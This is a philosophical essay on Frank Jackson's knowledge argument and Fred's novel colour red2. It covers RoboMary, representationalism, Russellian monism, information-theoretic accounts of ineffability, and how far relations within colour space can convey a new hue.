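Alter is right, and Dennett's own story supports him. RoboMary already knows everything about state B from her model before she adjusts herself. If that were enough to know what red looks like, she would not need to enter the state, yet Dennett credits her with the knowledge only once she has entered it. The story therefore fits Lewis's ability hypothesis better than the view that Mary gains nothing, because RoboMary still has to acquire the dispositions of someone who has seen red, even though she knows from her physical knowledge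 how to do so.

*What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) traces the disagreement to Dennett's view that there is no definite answer to what an experience really is. If he were right, there might be nothing for RoboMary to miss while she studied her model. But the RoboMary story gives people who doubt that view no reason to accept it.

Fred's friends would have a harder task than RoboMary. She lacks only colour cameras, and even when locked she can work out how she would react with the lock removed. Fred's friends have no such lock, so they would have to model themselves with a different visual system, then find out whether their real brains could enter the state that seeing red2 would produce. If so, they might know how red2 looks but still be unable to sort Fred's tomatoes. If not, they would need the surgery Jackson imagines.

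### Imagining a brain state

Paul Churchland thought that Mary might be able to imagine red from a description of its effect on the brain. In *The Direct Introspection of Brain States*, he supposes that she has learned to describe her own experiences in the terms of a completed neuroscience. Where other people would say they were seeing grey, she notices a certain rate of firing in a certain layer of her cortex. If seeing red is a firing rate of 90 hertz in what Churchland calls the gamma network, Mary knows what that state is and might imagine being in it, though she never has been. Researchers could test her by showing her something red and asking what her brain was doing. Churchland sees no reason why she couldn't answer correctly by introspection alone.

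Churchland's evidence comes from music. Beginners hear a chord as a single sound, but trained musicians can hear the notes in it. The best can read the name of an unusual chord, imagine how it would sound, and pick it out when someone plays three or four chords. Colours, like chords to a beginner, don't seem to have parts. He suggests the experience of a colour may be like a three-note chord, since colour vision depends on three types of cone.

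The musician has heard the notes before, though, and Mary probably hasn't. Under steady light, black, white and grey things excite her three types of cone in nearly the same proportions, so she is like someone who has heard only one chord, played at different volumes. She would know from theory that the chord had three notes, but she might never learn to hear them separately or to imagine one sounding much louder than the rest. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes Patricia Churchland, another philosopher who thinks Mary might succeed, as predicting that a perfected neuroscience will resemble today's no more than modern physics resembles Aristotle's. That is a good reason not to be sure that Mary would fail, but it is no reason to expect her to succeed.

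People who have already seen some colours are better placed to work out what a new one looks like. Alter describes how Paul Churchland used a model of opponent cells in 2005 to predict that tiring these cells should produce afterimages in colours that no surface can have, such as a yellow as dark as black and an orange more orange than any ordinary one. Pete Mandik uses the prediction in a story about two people who have seen the usual colours. Only one of them, Hyperbolic Mary, knows the theory, so the strange orange will surprise her less. Mandik concludes that intuition alone can't establish that people must see red to know what it looks like. Alter replies that the knowledge argument doesn't need that claim, and that Mandik gives no reason to think Hyperbolic Mary could deduce the look of the orange from physical facts. She has also seen ordinary orange, which she can exaggerate in her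 imagination.

Olo, the very saturated blue-green that the Berkeley team produced with a laser, is a similar case. A trichromat could perhaps imagine it fairly well by starting from teal. If red2 is a new elementary hue, however, it is not a combination of hues that trichromats already know. Paul Churchland accepts that some of a bat's experiences may be beyond human imagination, because its brain probably contains machinery that ours lacks. He takes this to show only that human brains have limits, and he could say the same about Fred's friends. But Jackson asked why people who knew every physical fact about red2 should need to imagine it at all.

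### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson gave up the knowledge argument because he stopped believing in epiphenomenalism, the view that qualia have no physical effects. If that view is right, the look of red did not make Mary exclaim when she saw a tomato, and it did not make Jackson write that physicalism leaves qualia out. In an interview with Garvey (2011), *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, he calls his old defence of epiphenomenalism "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

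In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson says that seeing red leaves a trace in memory, which is how we know what red looks like when we aren't seeing it. In general, he says, we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Physical causes can fully explain Mary's new opinion about red, so she has no good reason to think that it reveals anything non-physical. Jackson also withdraws his comparison of qualia with newspapers. We can infer one paper's report of a match from another's only because we know how newspapers work, and we know that from their effects on us. If qualia had no effects, we could never have learned which brain states they accompany.

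Dennett had made a similar objection. He imagined people who believe that fourteen gremlins live in each cylinder of a car engine but have no mass, no energy and no effect on how the engine runs. Nobody could have a reason to believe there are fourteen rather than thirteen. He noted that an epiphenomenalist could reply that qualia affect non-physical beliefs. But those beliefs could not affect what anyone said, so people who lost their qualia would stop believing in qualia and still talk about them as before.

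The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better defence, which is that you may be able to know about your own experience without the experience causing that knowledge. Perhaps having a pain is enough evidence that you are in pain. This would justify the belief, but people's reports of their qualia would still be true only by luck, since people would make the same reports without the qualia.

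The problem with epiphenomenalism does not directly undermine the knowledge argument, because a dualist can hold that qualia affect the brain. Jackson rejected this option because he thought physical causes explain everything Mary does. He was therefore convinced that his argument went wrong somewhere, but he told Garvey that for a while he didn't know where.

### Experience as representation

Jackson settled on representationalism, the view that to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way. When you look at a tomato and try to attend to your experience, you find only the tomato and its apparent colour. In *Mind and Illusion*, he concludes that redness is a property the experience represents the tomato as having, not a property of the experience itself. An experience can represent something as square when nothing square is there, just as people can believe in fairies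 when there are none. So if the redness we seem to see has no place in physics, a physicalist can reply that nothing has that property.

Jackson also explains why Mary would seem to discover a new property. Finding out something complicated usually takes time. To learn whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the season, for example, you have to gather a lot of records. Colour vision gives us complicated information about how surfaces compare, but it does so at a glance, as quickly as we see that something is round. We therefore mistake colour for a simple property of surfaces, and since physics contains no such property, we suppose it must be non-physical.

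When Garvey asked what an experience of red represents, Jackson said he sometimes thinks colour is an illusion. At other times he thinks that seeing a tomato as red means representing it as very similar to blood, very different from the sky, closer to pink things than to black ones, and likely to catch the eye. Mary could have learned all this in her room. After her release she enters a new kind of state, which represents colour, shape and position together in great detail and affects her beliefs in its own way. Jackson now agrees with Lewis and Nemirow that knowing what red looks like is being able to recognise, remember and imagine this state.

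In 1986, Jackson argued against the view that Mary gains only new abilities when she first sees colour. He imagined that Mary, after seeing her first tomato, remembers a lecture on scepticism about other minds and begins to doubt whether tomatoes look the same to other people. He pointed out that she can't be doubting her own abilities, because she has them whether or not tomatoes look the same to others. The later Jackson could answer that she is wondering whether other people represent tomatoes as she does, and that physical facts would settle this.

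Representationalism may not remove the intuition that Mary learns something. We can tell people what believers in fairies believe without making them believe it too, but Mary seems not to know what other people's experiences represent tomatoes as being like. If those experiences are mistaken, she doesn't seem to know what the mistake is. The list of similarities is supposed to tell her, but most people who have seen red will feel that it leaves out the redness. Jackson admits to a "residual feeling" of this kind, which he calls a hangover from the old confusion. Garvey remained unconvinced after the interview, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alter for the view that the knowledge argument may be just as strong when restated in representationalist terms. Physicalists can use Jackson's account to explain where the mistake could lie, but it gives other people little reason to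 think there is one.

On this account, Fred represents red1 and red2 tomatoes as differing about as much as yellow and blue things do. His friends could learn this from a complete science, along with every other similarity and difference that his experience represents. If his experience represented only these relations, his friends would then know every fact about how red2 looks, and the surgeons could give them only new abilities. But if red2 also looked some way that the relations left out, Jackson's original argument would apply again.

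### Two meanings of "physical"

If Mary does learn a new fact, whether that makes physicalism false depends on what "physical" means. It can mean whatever physics and the sciences built on it describe, or whatever physical objects are really like, including anything those sciences leave out. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar calls these the theory-based and object-based conceptions.

They could differ because physics describes things by what they do. Mass, for example, is a matter of how strongly an object resists being pushed and attracts other objects. The rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not what it is made of. *Notes on Daniel Stoljar's "Two Conceptions of the Physical"* (2008), by a blogger called exapologist, explains that for Stoljar all the properties in physical theory are relational in this way. A full account of an object would also need its intrinsic properties, meaning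 what it is like in itself. Mary might learn nothing about those from her lectures.

Even as a dualist, Jackson had argued that science might miss a lot. Garvey recalls that Jackson imagined intelligent slugs at the bottom of the ocean whose science works well for them. The tough-minded ones among them insist that it covers everything. We can see that they are wrong, and a more intelligent being might think the same about us.

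Stoljar uses the two conceptions to untangle four claims that all have some appeal but can't all be true:

1. If physicalism is true, someone could in principle deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts.
2. Nobody could deduce them, even in principle.
3. If physicalism is false, epiphenomenalism is true.
4. Epiphenomenalism is false.

According to the abstract of his 2001 paper, which the blog *explaining supervenience* (2006) reproduces, each conception makes one of these claims easy to reject. If "physical" covers only what physics describes, the third claim is doubtful. Experience might belong to the intrinsic nature of matter and so have effects, even though physics doesn't describe it. If "physical" also covers the intrinsic nature of matter, the second claim is doubtful. Mary may fail to deduce how red looks only because her lectures left that nature out.

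A future physics might include what a new colour looks like. The philosopher Carl Hempel saw a difficulty with defining the physical in terms of physics, because today's physics is incomplete and nobody knows what a finished one will contain. So we can't be sure that Mary could learn a finished physics from black-and-white television. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reply that a finished physics will, like today's, describe only structure and how it changes over time, which black-and-white lectures could convey. This is a reasonable guess from the history of physics so far.

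### Dualism and Russellian monism

If matter has no hidden nature that bears on experience, then the new fact Mary learns implies dualism, the view that qualia exist in addition to everything physical. A dualist must either face the problems that led Jackson to abandon dualism or reject the popular view that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

The other possibility is Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, who discussed the limits of physics in *The Analysis of Matter* in 1927. Alter and Nagasawa's *What is Russellian Monism?* describes it as the view that consciousness fills a gap in the picture of nature that physics gives. In one well-known version, the properties that make up experience also underlie mass and charge. Some Russellian monists hold that these properties are not themselves experiences and make up experiences only when they combine in the right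 way, so an electron need not have experiences. On the object-based conception, the view could count as a kind of physicalism.

In *The Matter of Consciousness*, Alter argues that the knowledge argument refutes every version of physicalism on which consciousness depends on what objective science reveals. He thinks that, with some further assumptions, it leads to Russellian monism. The University of Alabama (2023) says the book focuses on the gap between the structural and phenomenal aspects of reality. In these terms, the argument is that Mary's lectures could teach her all about structure, so she could work out the look of red if it were structural. Its conclusion doesn't depend on how anyone defines "physical". Dennett and the later Jackson would have to answer that the look of red is structural after all, consisting of dispositions or similarities that Mary could know about in her room.

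Russellian monism is attractive because it promises to integrate consciousness "deeply into the natural, causal order", as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Current Controversies in Philosophy of Mind* puts it. The look of red would be part of what makes a brain behave as it does. Jackson told Garvey that matter may well have a hidden nature, but this makes no difference to the mind. He imagined a world that matches ours in everything science can describe but has a different underlying nature. A patient having surgery without anaesthetic there would scream just as loudly, and Jackson concluded that the patient would feel just as much pain.

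Screaming doesn't entail pain, so a Russellian monist can say that the pain in Jackson's example might feel different or be absent. But if people in both worlds say the same things about their pain, the hidden nature doesn't seem to explain why they say them. This difficulty resembles what Chalmers calls the paradox of phenomenal judgment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a real problem for every non-physicalist theory of consciousness. Russellian monism gives qualia a causal role, but it has yet to show that they help to explain our beliefs about them.

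If dualism is true, Fred's friends would need both physics and the laws that link brain states to qualia to know how red2 looks. They could understand a law about ordinary red, because they can remember the look it refers to, but they have no such memory of red2. If the laws followed a general pattern, though, the friends might be able to tell from Fred's brain, without relying on his word, whether red2 was a shade of red or a new elementary hue.

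Russellian monism gives people who can't see red2 slightly more hope of knowing how it looks. Their brains are made of the same kinds of matter as Fred's, so red2 might be a new combination of ingredients that already make up their own experiences. Someone who knew the ingredients and how they combine could perhaps deduce how red2 looks. But seeing familiar colours doesn't reveal these ingredients separately, and no science describes them. *Stoljar's Epistemic View and Non-Standard Physicalism*, from Closer To Truth, quotes Stoljar's more recent opinion that we "may never have a complete theory of the world". If he is right, the look of red2 might follow from facts about Fred's brain that nobody, including Fred, will ever know.

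## Why can a new colour not be described to those who lack it?

Fred has often tried to explain red1 and red2 to his friends, and he has always failed. Three claims about describing colours need separate arguments. The first is that nobody can convey a new colour to people who have never seen it. The second is that even people who see the same colours can't fully convey a fine shade to each other. The third is Jackson's conclusion that how a colour looks is a fact that no physical account contains. The first two are about what speakers can convey to listeners, and both could be true in a wholly physical world, so Fred's failure doesn't show that his colour is beyond physics.

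### Ineffable to whom?

Jackson allows that Fred might teach his words to children who inherit his eyes. A daughter who did could fetch a red2 tomato when he asked for one, disagree with him about whether a scarf was red2, and understand him when he said that a sunset was red2 with a little yellow in it. They could talk about red2 as easily as other people talk about red. The colour would be ineffable for Fred's neighbours, meaning that words couldn't convey it to them, but not for his daughter. The women in studies of tetrachromacy have used ordinary colour words, but if two of them saw the same novel hue, they could compare samples and agree on a name for it.

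A gap in physics, by contrast, would be the same for every reader. If a complete physical account leaves out the look of red2, it leaves it out even for Fred. He might recognise which colour the account is about because he remembers seeing it, but he would know its look from memory and not from the account.

Information can also be impossible to put into words when no experience is involved. A camera that records 24 bits of colour for each point in a picture can distinguish nearly 17 million colours. Suppose its only output is words from a list of 16 colour terms. It could not convey an exact shade to another camera of the same kind, and a camera that recorded only light and dark could not use the words at all. Nobody would infer from this that the colour cameras had registered something non-physical. Conversely, if dualism were true and everyone had the same experiences, people could still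 talk about colours without difficulty.

A real tetrachromat's failure to describe her colours might still be a clue to what she sees. Newall quotes a report in the magazine Discover that cDa29 cannot describe how her colour vision compares with other people's, just as they could not tell a dichromat what red looks like. He takes this to imply that Jordan thinks cDa29 sees novel colours, since finer shades of familiar ones would be easy to describe. The inference would be good if cDa29 had tried to describe her colours and failed, but, as Hardin complained, nobody had asked her, so the remark may only express a general belief about what tetrachromats could tell us.

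### Locke's simple ideas

John Locke gave the classic explanation in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He held that to define a word is to list the ideas that make up its meaning. Someone who knew all the colours but had never seen a rainbow could learn what one looks like from a description of its shape, size, position and order of colours. But Locke counted a colour as a simple idea, one without parts, so a definition would have nothing to list. He gives the example of a studious blind man who, after long enquiry, claimed to understand what scarlet was and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

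Locke's account predicts that people can describe a new colour to someone who knows the colours it blends, unless it is elementary and so not a blend at all. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) makes a modern version of this claim, that no description will convey an experience unlike any the reader has had. The failure of Fred's friends to picture red2 therefore fits Jackson's claim that red2 is a colour of its own.

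Perhaps colours only seem to have no parts. In 1988 Dennett suggested an experiment with a guitar. When you pluck the lowest string, most people hear one sound that they can't break down. When you pluck it again with a finger resting lightly over the octave fret, they hear a purer note an octave higher. When you then pluck the open string a third time, they can hear the higher note within the original sound. That note was also there the first time, and it helped them to tell that the instrument was a guitar and not a lute. Now that they have learned to hear it, they can describe a sound that they couldn't describe before.

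Paul Churchland hoped that people might learn to analyse colours in a similar way, but nobody has shown that they can. Locke may therefore be right about colours as we experience them now, but this doesn't explain why Mary's textbooks should fail too. Neuroscience describes cones and brain cells, which have plenty of parts, rather than defining red by the parts of its look. To extend Locke's point to Mary, we would have to add that no description of the brain is a description of how red looks, and many physicalists deny that.

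### What no lesson can supply

Lewis's explanation does not require colours to be simple. His C-38 locomotive has many parts, and a listener who has heard every part described may still be unable to recognise it. On his view, Fred's friends lack the abilities that go with red2, and a description won't give them those abilities.

If Lewis is right, longer or more precise descriptions wouldn't help Fred's friends, but the right surgery would. Lewis can also explain the case of Fred's daughter. When Fred says "red2", the word prompts her to use abilities she already has.

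### Too much for words

Dennett thinks such experiences are hard to describe because we have too few words, not because words are the wrong kind of thing. He imagines reading in a bird book that an osprey's cry is a series of short, sharp whistles. The description rules out many sounds but fits many others. When he then hears an osprey, he learns which of these is its cry. He calls such an experience "practically ineffable" because it carries far more information than the book's description.

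Dennett compares this with the Rosenbergs' torn cardboard box. No convenient phrase describes the shape of the torn edge, but you can identify it as whatever shape fits the other half. He thinks we do much the same when we seem to point inwardly at the look of red, because we are referring to a property of things in the world through our own ability to respond to it. The shape of the cardboard is entirely physical, and someone with enough patience could measure it. So on this account, ineffability comes in degrees, and a good enough description would remove it.

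In the 1990s, Diana Raffman developed an explanation based on memory. People can distinguish a vast number of colours side by side, but she quotes Hurvich's estimate that they can reliably identify only a dozen or so hues seen one at a time. A word is useful only if its users can recognise the same thing again. Most shades can't have useful names because we forget exactly how they looked almost as soon as we turn away. Raffman found the same pattern in music, where listeners hear slight differences of pitch that they can neither name nor remember.

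Her account predicts that people can't describe exact shades even to others with the same eyes, or to themselves a day later. It also predicts that the difficulty disappears while two people can both see the sample, since one can say "this shade". Both predictions fit ordinary experience with paint charts. But the account can't explain why Fred fails to convey the difference between red1 and red2 to his friends. He says the two differ as much as yellow and blue do, so he would have no trouble remembering which was which. His friends' memories aren't at fault either, because they have never seen the difference.

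Dennett's account faces a related problem. Fred can tell his friends whether each tomato is red1 or red2, which takes only one yes-or-no answer per tomato, but they still won't know how red2 looks. Dennett can reply that seeing red2 involves much more than the label. It also involves all the ways the colour affects Fred, including what it reminds him of and which colours it clashes with. That is a lot of information to convey in words, and doing so would be slow. But a complete physical account would include all of it, and Dennett accepts that someone with such an account would know how red2 looks.

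### Ineffability as lost information

The idea that words carry too little can be made exact. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, treat the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the amount that goes missing on the way to a report. If S is the experience and M is what the person says about it, the missing amount is

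H(S|M) = H(S) − I(S;M).

H(S) is the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to specify which experience the person is having, and I(S;M) is how many of those bits the report supplies. For the camera with 16 words, specifying a colour takes 24 bits if all its colours are equally likely. A word supplies 4 of those bits if each word covers the same number of colours. That leaves 20 bits unspecified, so the colour could be any of about a million.

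Ji and colleagues argue that people lose information before they speak. Activity in working memory tends to settle into one of a limited set of stable patterns, called attractors, as a ball rolls to the bottom of whichever bowl it lands in. Many paths lead to the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show which path was taken. If speech draws only on the settled pattern, a report can't contain more information about the experience than the pattern does. This would be a possible mechanism for Raffman's limit on memory. The model leaves open whether the experience consists of the whole path or just the pattern at the end. If it is just the pattern, information about the experience is lost only when the person puts it into words.

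People also notice that they are leaving something out. In an experiment George Sperling published in 1960, people briefly saw a grid of letters. They could usually name the letters in whichever row he asked for, but not the rest, though they knew they had seen more. Ji and colleagues suggest that the settled pattern may include an estimate of how much information the brain lost in reaching it. A purely physical system could then truthfully report that its experience was richer than it could say.

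To explain why some listeners understand more than others, the researchers switch to a different measure. They ask how long a computer program would have to be to reconstruct the speaker's experience from the message and the listener's brain. On average, the shortest such program is no longer than

H(S|m) + K(speaker|listener) + c.

Here H(S|m) is the uncertainty that remains after the particular message m, even for someone who knows how the speaker's brain works. K(speaker|listener) is the length of the shortest program that turns a description of how the listener's brain works into a description of how the speaker's does, and c is a constant. K is small for people with similar brains, so they can convey a lot to each other in a few words. If the listener has been blind from birth, K may be so large that the listener's own brain hardly helps them understand what red is like.

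This seems to explain why Fred's daughter understands him and his neighbours don't. However, the formula only sets a maximum on how much information can go missing, so a large K allows a large loss but doesn't guarantee one.

A bigger problem with applying the formula to Mary is that it doesn't capture the difference in how brains work that, according to Ji and colleagues, separates her from people who see colour. They add that "cognitive dissimilarity is not equivalent to knowledge inadequacy", since knowing how a brain responds to red doesn't make your own brain respond that way. That is a sensible thing for a physicalist to say. Mary has memorised a complete description of other people's brains, so a short program could find that description in her memory and print it out, which makes K small. She can also know exactly what state another person's brain is in, so by this measure she need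 not be missing anything about that person's experience, yet most people think she doesn't know what red looks like.

Ji and colleagues consider their view closest to Lewis's view that Mary gains an ability. Their remark about how brains respond fits Lewis's view, but the count of missing bits adds little support for it.

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) also relies on the quantity of information. The optic nerve carries tens of millions of bits per second, while people can consciously report a few hundred at most. The paper traces our puzzlement about consciousness to the discomfort of constantly losing so much when we speak. But if quantity were the main problem, a crowded street should seem far more ineffable than a plain red wall. The street does take longer to describe, but a person blind from birth could learn a great deal about it from a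 friend, and would find the redness of the wall the hardest thing to grasp.

Ji and colleagues could reply that even plain red is rich, because people associate it with so much else and call it warm or aggressive. But people can say these things about red, and a blind person can understand them.

### A mind that cannot say what it has learned

A writer called orthonormal proposes, in a series of LessWrong posts that began in 2011 with *Seeing Red*, that an event seems ineffable when we are conscious of it but most of the brain's processing is unconscious. Other mental events never seem ineffable, however complicated they are. *Seeing Red* compares seeing a colour with counting sheep. On this account, counting is conscious work, so if Mary had never counted more than 100 things and then counted 113 sheep, we wouldn't expect her to marvel at what 113 looks like. Digestion seldom reaches consciousness,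 so people don't marvel at what their small intestine does with a pineapple, though they may marvel at the taste.

The later posts describe an imaginary creature whose mind is a network of simple parts. Its conscious parts are the ones connected to language. The creature knows all about colour vision, including its own, but its colour system has never been active. When it first sees red, that system forms many new connections, which also change the conscious parts of the network.

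A mechanism in the creature detects big shifts of this kind and searches for the new connection that caused them, so that the creature can tell others what it has learned. But the mechanism searches only the conscious parts, and the new connections are outside them. The creature therefore announces that it has learned something about colour, but can't say what. No amount of study could have prevented this, because describing a connection doesn't create it, just as, in Orthonormal's comparison, drawing a bridge on a map of California doesn't build one.

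On this account, Mary would feel on leaving her room that she had learned something inexpressible, whereas Dennett expects her to have no such feeling. She would not be surprised, because she could have worked out beforehand that she would feel this way.

To work as a general theory of ineffability, the theory still has to explain why language can express the results of unconscious work in some cases but not in the case of red. When you hear a sentence, for example, your brain sorts out the grammar unconsciously and you become conscious of the meaning, which you can usually put into other words.

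Orthonormal concludes that the story of Mary can't be a valid argument against physicalism because the same argument would apply to a wholly physical creature, but this doesn't quite follow. The creature says it has learned something, but its mechanism may have misfired without it learning any new fact. In that case, the argument about the creature would be valid but have a false premise. To use this against Jackson, orthonormal must show that Mary's new knowledge is a misfire too. The model only shows how that could happen, though this is still useful to a physicalist.

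### Does explaining ineffability answer the knowledge argument?

A defender of the knowledge argument can accept most of these explanations, because Jackson's argument concerns what Mary knows rather than what anyone can say. Jackson gives her every physical fact and as much time as she needs, so the limits that Dennett, Raffman and Ji's team describe, such as having only a few words from Fred or a memory that holds a dozen hues, don't apply to her. Someone who believes in qualia can also explain why they are ineffable. *The Qualities of Qualia* (de Léon, 1997) defends the traditional idea of qualia against Dennett, then suggests explanations of their ineffability.

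A reader who commented on *Seeing Red* made the defender's case in another way. A description of a brain state doesn't put you into that state, but someone who knew everything about nuclear fusion wouldn't need a fusion reaction inside their body to complete their knowledge, and being a plant would add nothing to a full description of photosynthesis. Why should experience be the only subject you can't understand without being in the state described? Lewis can answer that skills are also hard to learn from books. That is a fair answer if Mary lacks a skill, but it doesn't show that a skill is all she lacks.

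The physicalist's best reply is that explaining ineffability removes a reason for believing in an extra fact. If our brains would lead us to call red indescribable whether or not its look was physical, our inability to describe it is no evidence either way. This reply works well against anyone who argues from the failure of words to something beyond physics, but less well against Jackson, who argues from Mary's ignorance. To answer him, physicalists have to explain why Mary would seem to learn a fact when she already knew them all. Lewis and orthonormal at least attempt to explain this, but a theory of how reports lose information doesn't address it.

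Still, the defender can't separate what Mary knows from what people can say, because she got her physical knowledge from lectures and books. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Owen Flanagan distinguished in 1992 between metaphysical physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and linguistic physicalism, the view that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical. He thought Mary's case might refute linguistic physicalism but not metaphysical physicalism, in which case how red looks would be a physical fact that no one could state in a lecture.

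A fact that physics can't express might still be physical in a broader sense. Moran (2023) calls a fact narrowly physical if fundamental physics reveals it, and broadly physical if narrowly physical facts wholly account for it. The look of red could then be broadly physical even if Mary could learn it only by leaving her room. A dualist may object that a fact isn't physical just because physical facts account for it, but if they completely accounted for the look of red, it is hard to see what the dualist would gain by refusing to call it physical. Moran's definition can't settle the more serious question of whether physical facts do account for the look of red.

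In 2019 Tom McClelland turned this uncertainty into a dilemma for the argument's defender, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. Nobody knows what a finished science would contain, so the defender must give a reason to think that it would not settle how red looks. If there is no such reason, we shouldn't accept the knowledge argument, but if there is one, we could use it to reject physicalism without mentioning Mary. This is a little unfair to Jackson, since a story can help people to see a reason that they would otherwise miss. But McClelland is right to ask for the reason, and it can't be that Fred's friends fail to understand him, because his daughter does understand him and may know no more physics than they do.

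## How much of a new colour can its relations to familiar colours convey?

Fred's friends have never seen red2, but they have seen thousands of other colours, and Fred could tell them where red2 fits among them. Such descriptions sometimes work very well. David Hume imagined someone who, in thirty years, has seen every colour except one shade of blue. Hume thought that if this person saw all the other shades of blue arranged from deepest to lightest, they would notice a gap and could fill it in imagination.

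The example was awkward for Hume, who held that every simple idea copies an earlier experience. He dismissed it as a rare exception, but *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra* argues that the example may well show his empiricism rests on a mistake.

Coordinates help explain why the missing shade is easy to place. Let x run from green at −1 to red at 1, y from blue to yellow, and z from black to white, with middle grey at zero on all three. If the shades on either side of the gap are at (0, −0.6, −0.2) and (0, −0.6, 0.2), the missing one is halfway between them, at (0, −0.6, 0).

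A dimension that trichromats can't see would add a fourth coordinate, which is zero for every familiar colour. It is also zero for the point halfway between two such colours and for any point further along the line through them. However many gaps Fred's friends fill, they will never arrive at a colour like (0, 0, 0, 1), a new hue at full strength with nothing red, green, blue or yellow in it.

### What would a new hue have to be like?

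In *Novel Colours*, the fullest discussion of Fred's colours, Thompson (1992) complains that Jackson never explained what a new hue would be. Such a hue would have to resemble red, green, yellow and blue in some way without being reddish, greenish, yellowish or bluish.

Greater sensitivity would be enough to see a missing shade of blue, but Jackson compares us with colour-blind people, which implies that Fred's vision has an extra dimension. Thompson infers that red2 must be a whole category, like red, with pale, vivid, light and dark shades. Fred therefore sees many new colours, and there may be a shade of red2 he has never seen.

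Perhaps Fred sees a kind of shimmer or lustre rather than a colour. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we have no agreed test for being a colour, except being one of ours. The philosopher Bernard Harrison went further and argued that a quality with no place among the colours we see can't be a colour. Thompson agrees that our colour space is full, so nobody could add a new hue to it without disturbing the rest. But the new hue could belong to a larger space that includes some or all of ours.

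Thompson counts the larger space as a colour space only if a route of resemblance leads from at least one familiar hue to the new one, and the new hue varies in lightness and saturation as other hues do. In the coordinates, a route from red at (1, 0, 0, 0) to the new hue at (0, 0, 0, 1) could pass through (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), a colour that looks equally like both. A shimmer that never blended with any hue would not meet the resemblance requirement.

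If every hue must have an opposite, Fred sees two new hues, at (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, −1). He could also see blends of three hues, while we can see blends of only two, because our four elementary hues form two opposing pairs and a blend can take only one from each. With a third pair, something could look reddish, yellowish and red2-ish at once. Thompson isn't certain that hues need opposites, since some people in Crane and Piantanida's experiment reported a reddish green.

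### What would we still be missing?

Thompson thinks all this already tells us a good deal about what Fred's experience is like, and he imagines what a finished science could add. Fred might say that one of his new hues is warm and light and seems to come forward, as red and yellow do, while the other is cool and dark and seems to recede. He could describe the feelings and memories each one stirs. Experimenters could count the smallest noticeable steps of hue between each new hue and each familiar one. They could find his fourth pigment, the gene for it and a third colour channel, and discover that one group of tomatoes reflects more near-ultraviolet light than the other.

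Jackson would reply that we still wouldn't know how red2 looks. Thompson asks what we'd be missing, and expects the answer to be the colour's intrinsic character. Colour scientists call a property of colour space intrinsic if it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Their main example is the number of noticeable steps between two colours, a relation that experimenters could measure in Fred. Philosophers usually use "intrinsic" for a simple quality that a colour has whatever its relations to other colours.

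Thompson thinks the belief in such qualities rests on little more than intuition. He quotes Terence Horgan, who called their existence "a self-evident fact" but "virtually impossible to argue for". Thompson also thinks the idea of a new hue counts against these qualities, because to make sense of red2 as a hue he had to describe its relations to other hues and break its shades down into hue, saturation and lightness.

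Like McClelland, he thinks we can't just assume that a finished science would leave out how red2 looks. He allows that people who gained Fred's vision might learn something, but he is unsure what kind of knowledge it would be.

His question is fair, but his argument shows only that red2 must have relations to other hues. It doesn't show that red2 has no other features. Similarly, a person must have relatives to be a cousin, but also has traits that a family tree doesn't show.

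### Two hues at the same distance

The four coordinates show more exactly what relations might leave out. If distance stands for dissimilarity, the distance from (0, 0, 0, 1) to any familiar colour (x, y, z, 0) is

√(x² + y² + z² + 1).

The distance from (0, 0, 0, −1) is the same, because squaring removes the minus sign. Grey, at (0, 0, 0, 0), is 1 away from each of the new hues, and red is about 1.41 away from each. For each new hue, Fred could give his friends a complete list of how similar it is to every colour they know, and the two lists would be identical. Yet the new hues are 2 apart, as far from each other as red is from green.

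Adding the distances between the new colours themselves wouldn't help, because all the distances would stay the same if we reversed the sign of every colour's fourth coordinate. Hume's missing shade, however, can be located uniquely in ordinary colour space by its distances from four familiar colours that don't all lie in one plane.

If ordinary colour space were this regular, a dichromat who sees only blues, yellows and greys would have the same trouble with red and green. They could learn that two more hues exist, opposite each other, and that each colour they see is equally far from both, but they could not tell from these distances which of the two was red.

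### A lopsided space

Structuralists about experience can reply that real colour space is not so regular. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, define structuralism as the view that an experience is of the type it is because of its relations to other experiences. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes the space that people's similarity judgements produce as circular, asymmetric and cone-shaped. The most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Thompson adds that blue and green look more like each other than either looks like red or yellow.

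Suppose Fred's new hues are lopsided too, at (0, 0, 0.3, 1) and (0, 0, −0.3, −1). The first is about 1.22 from white and 1.64 from black, and for the second these distances are reversed. His friends could tell the two apart by description, since the first is lighter. If surgeons later gave them Fred's visual system, they could name each hue at first sight without asking him.

Nida-Rümelin's Marianna could have used the same method to identify the colours of her four slides, without using a brain scanner or seeing the sky. If all four colours were vivid, the lightest would be yellow, and the one least like it would be blue. Of the remaining two, the one more like yellow would be red.

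So a colour's relations to other colours can be enough for someone to identify it when they are looking at it, but don't seem to be enough for them to imagine it before seeing it. Marianna could have known for years that yellow was the lightest of the four without being able to imagine it, and Fred's friends could likewise know that red2 was the lighter of the new pair.

A structuralist therefore has to make the stronger claim that a colour's place in a lopsided space fixes how it looks. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) defends an account of this general kind, understanding mental qualities through their relations in such spaces. The approach goes back to Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine. Macpherson gives the opposing view that the physiology of vision explains the structure of our colours but not the particular redness of red, since an entirely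 different set of qualities with the same relations would fit the physiology just as well.

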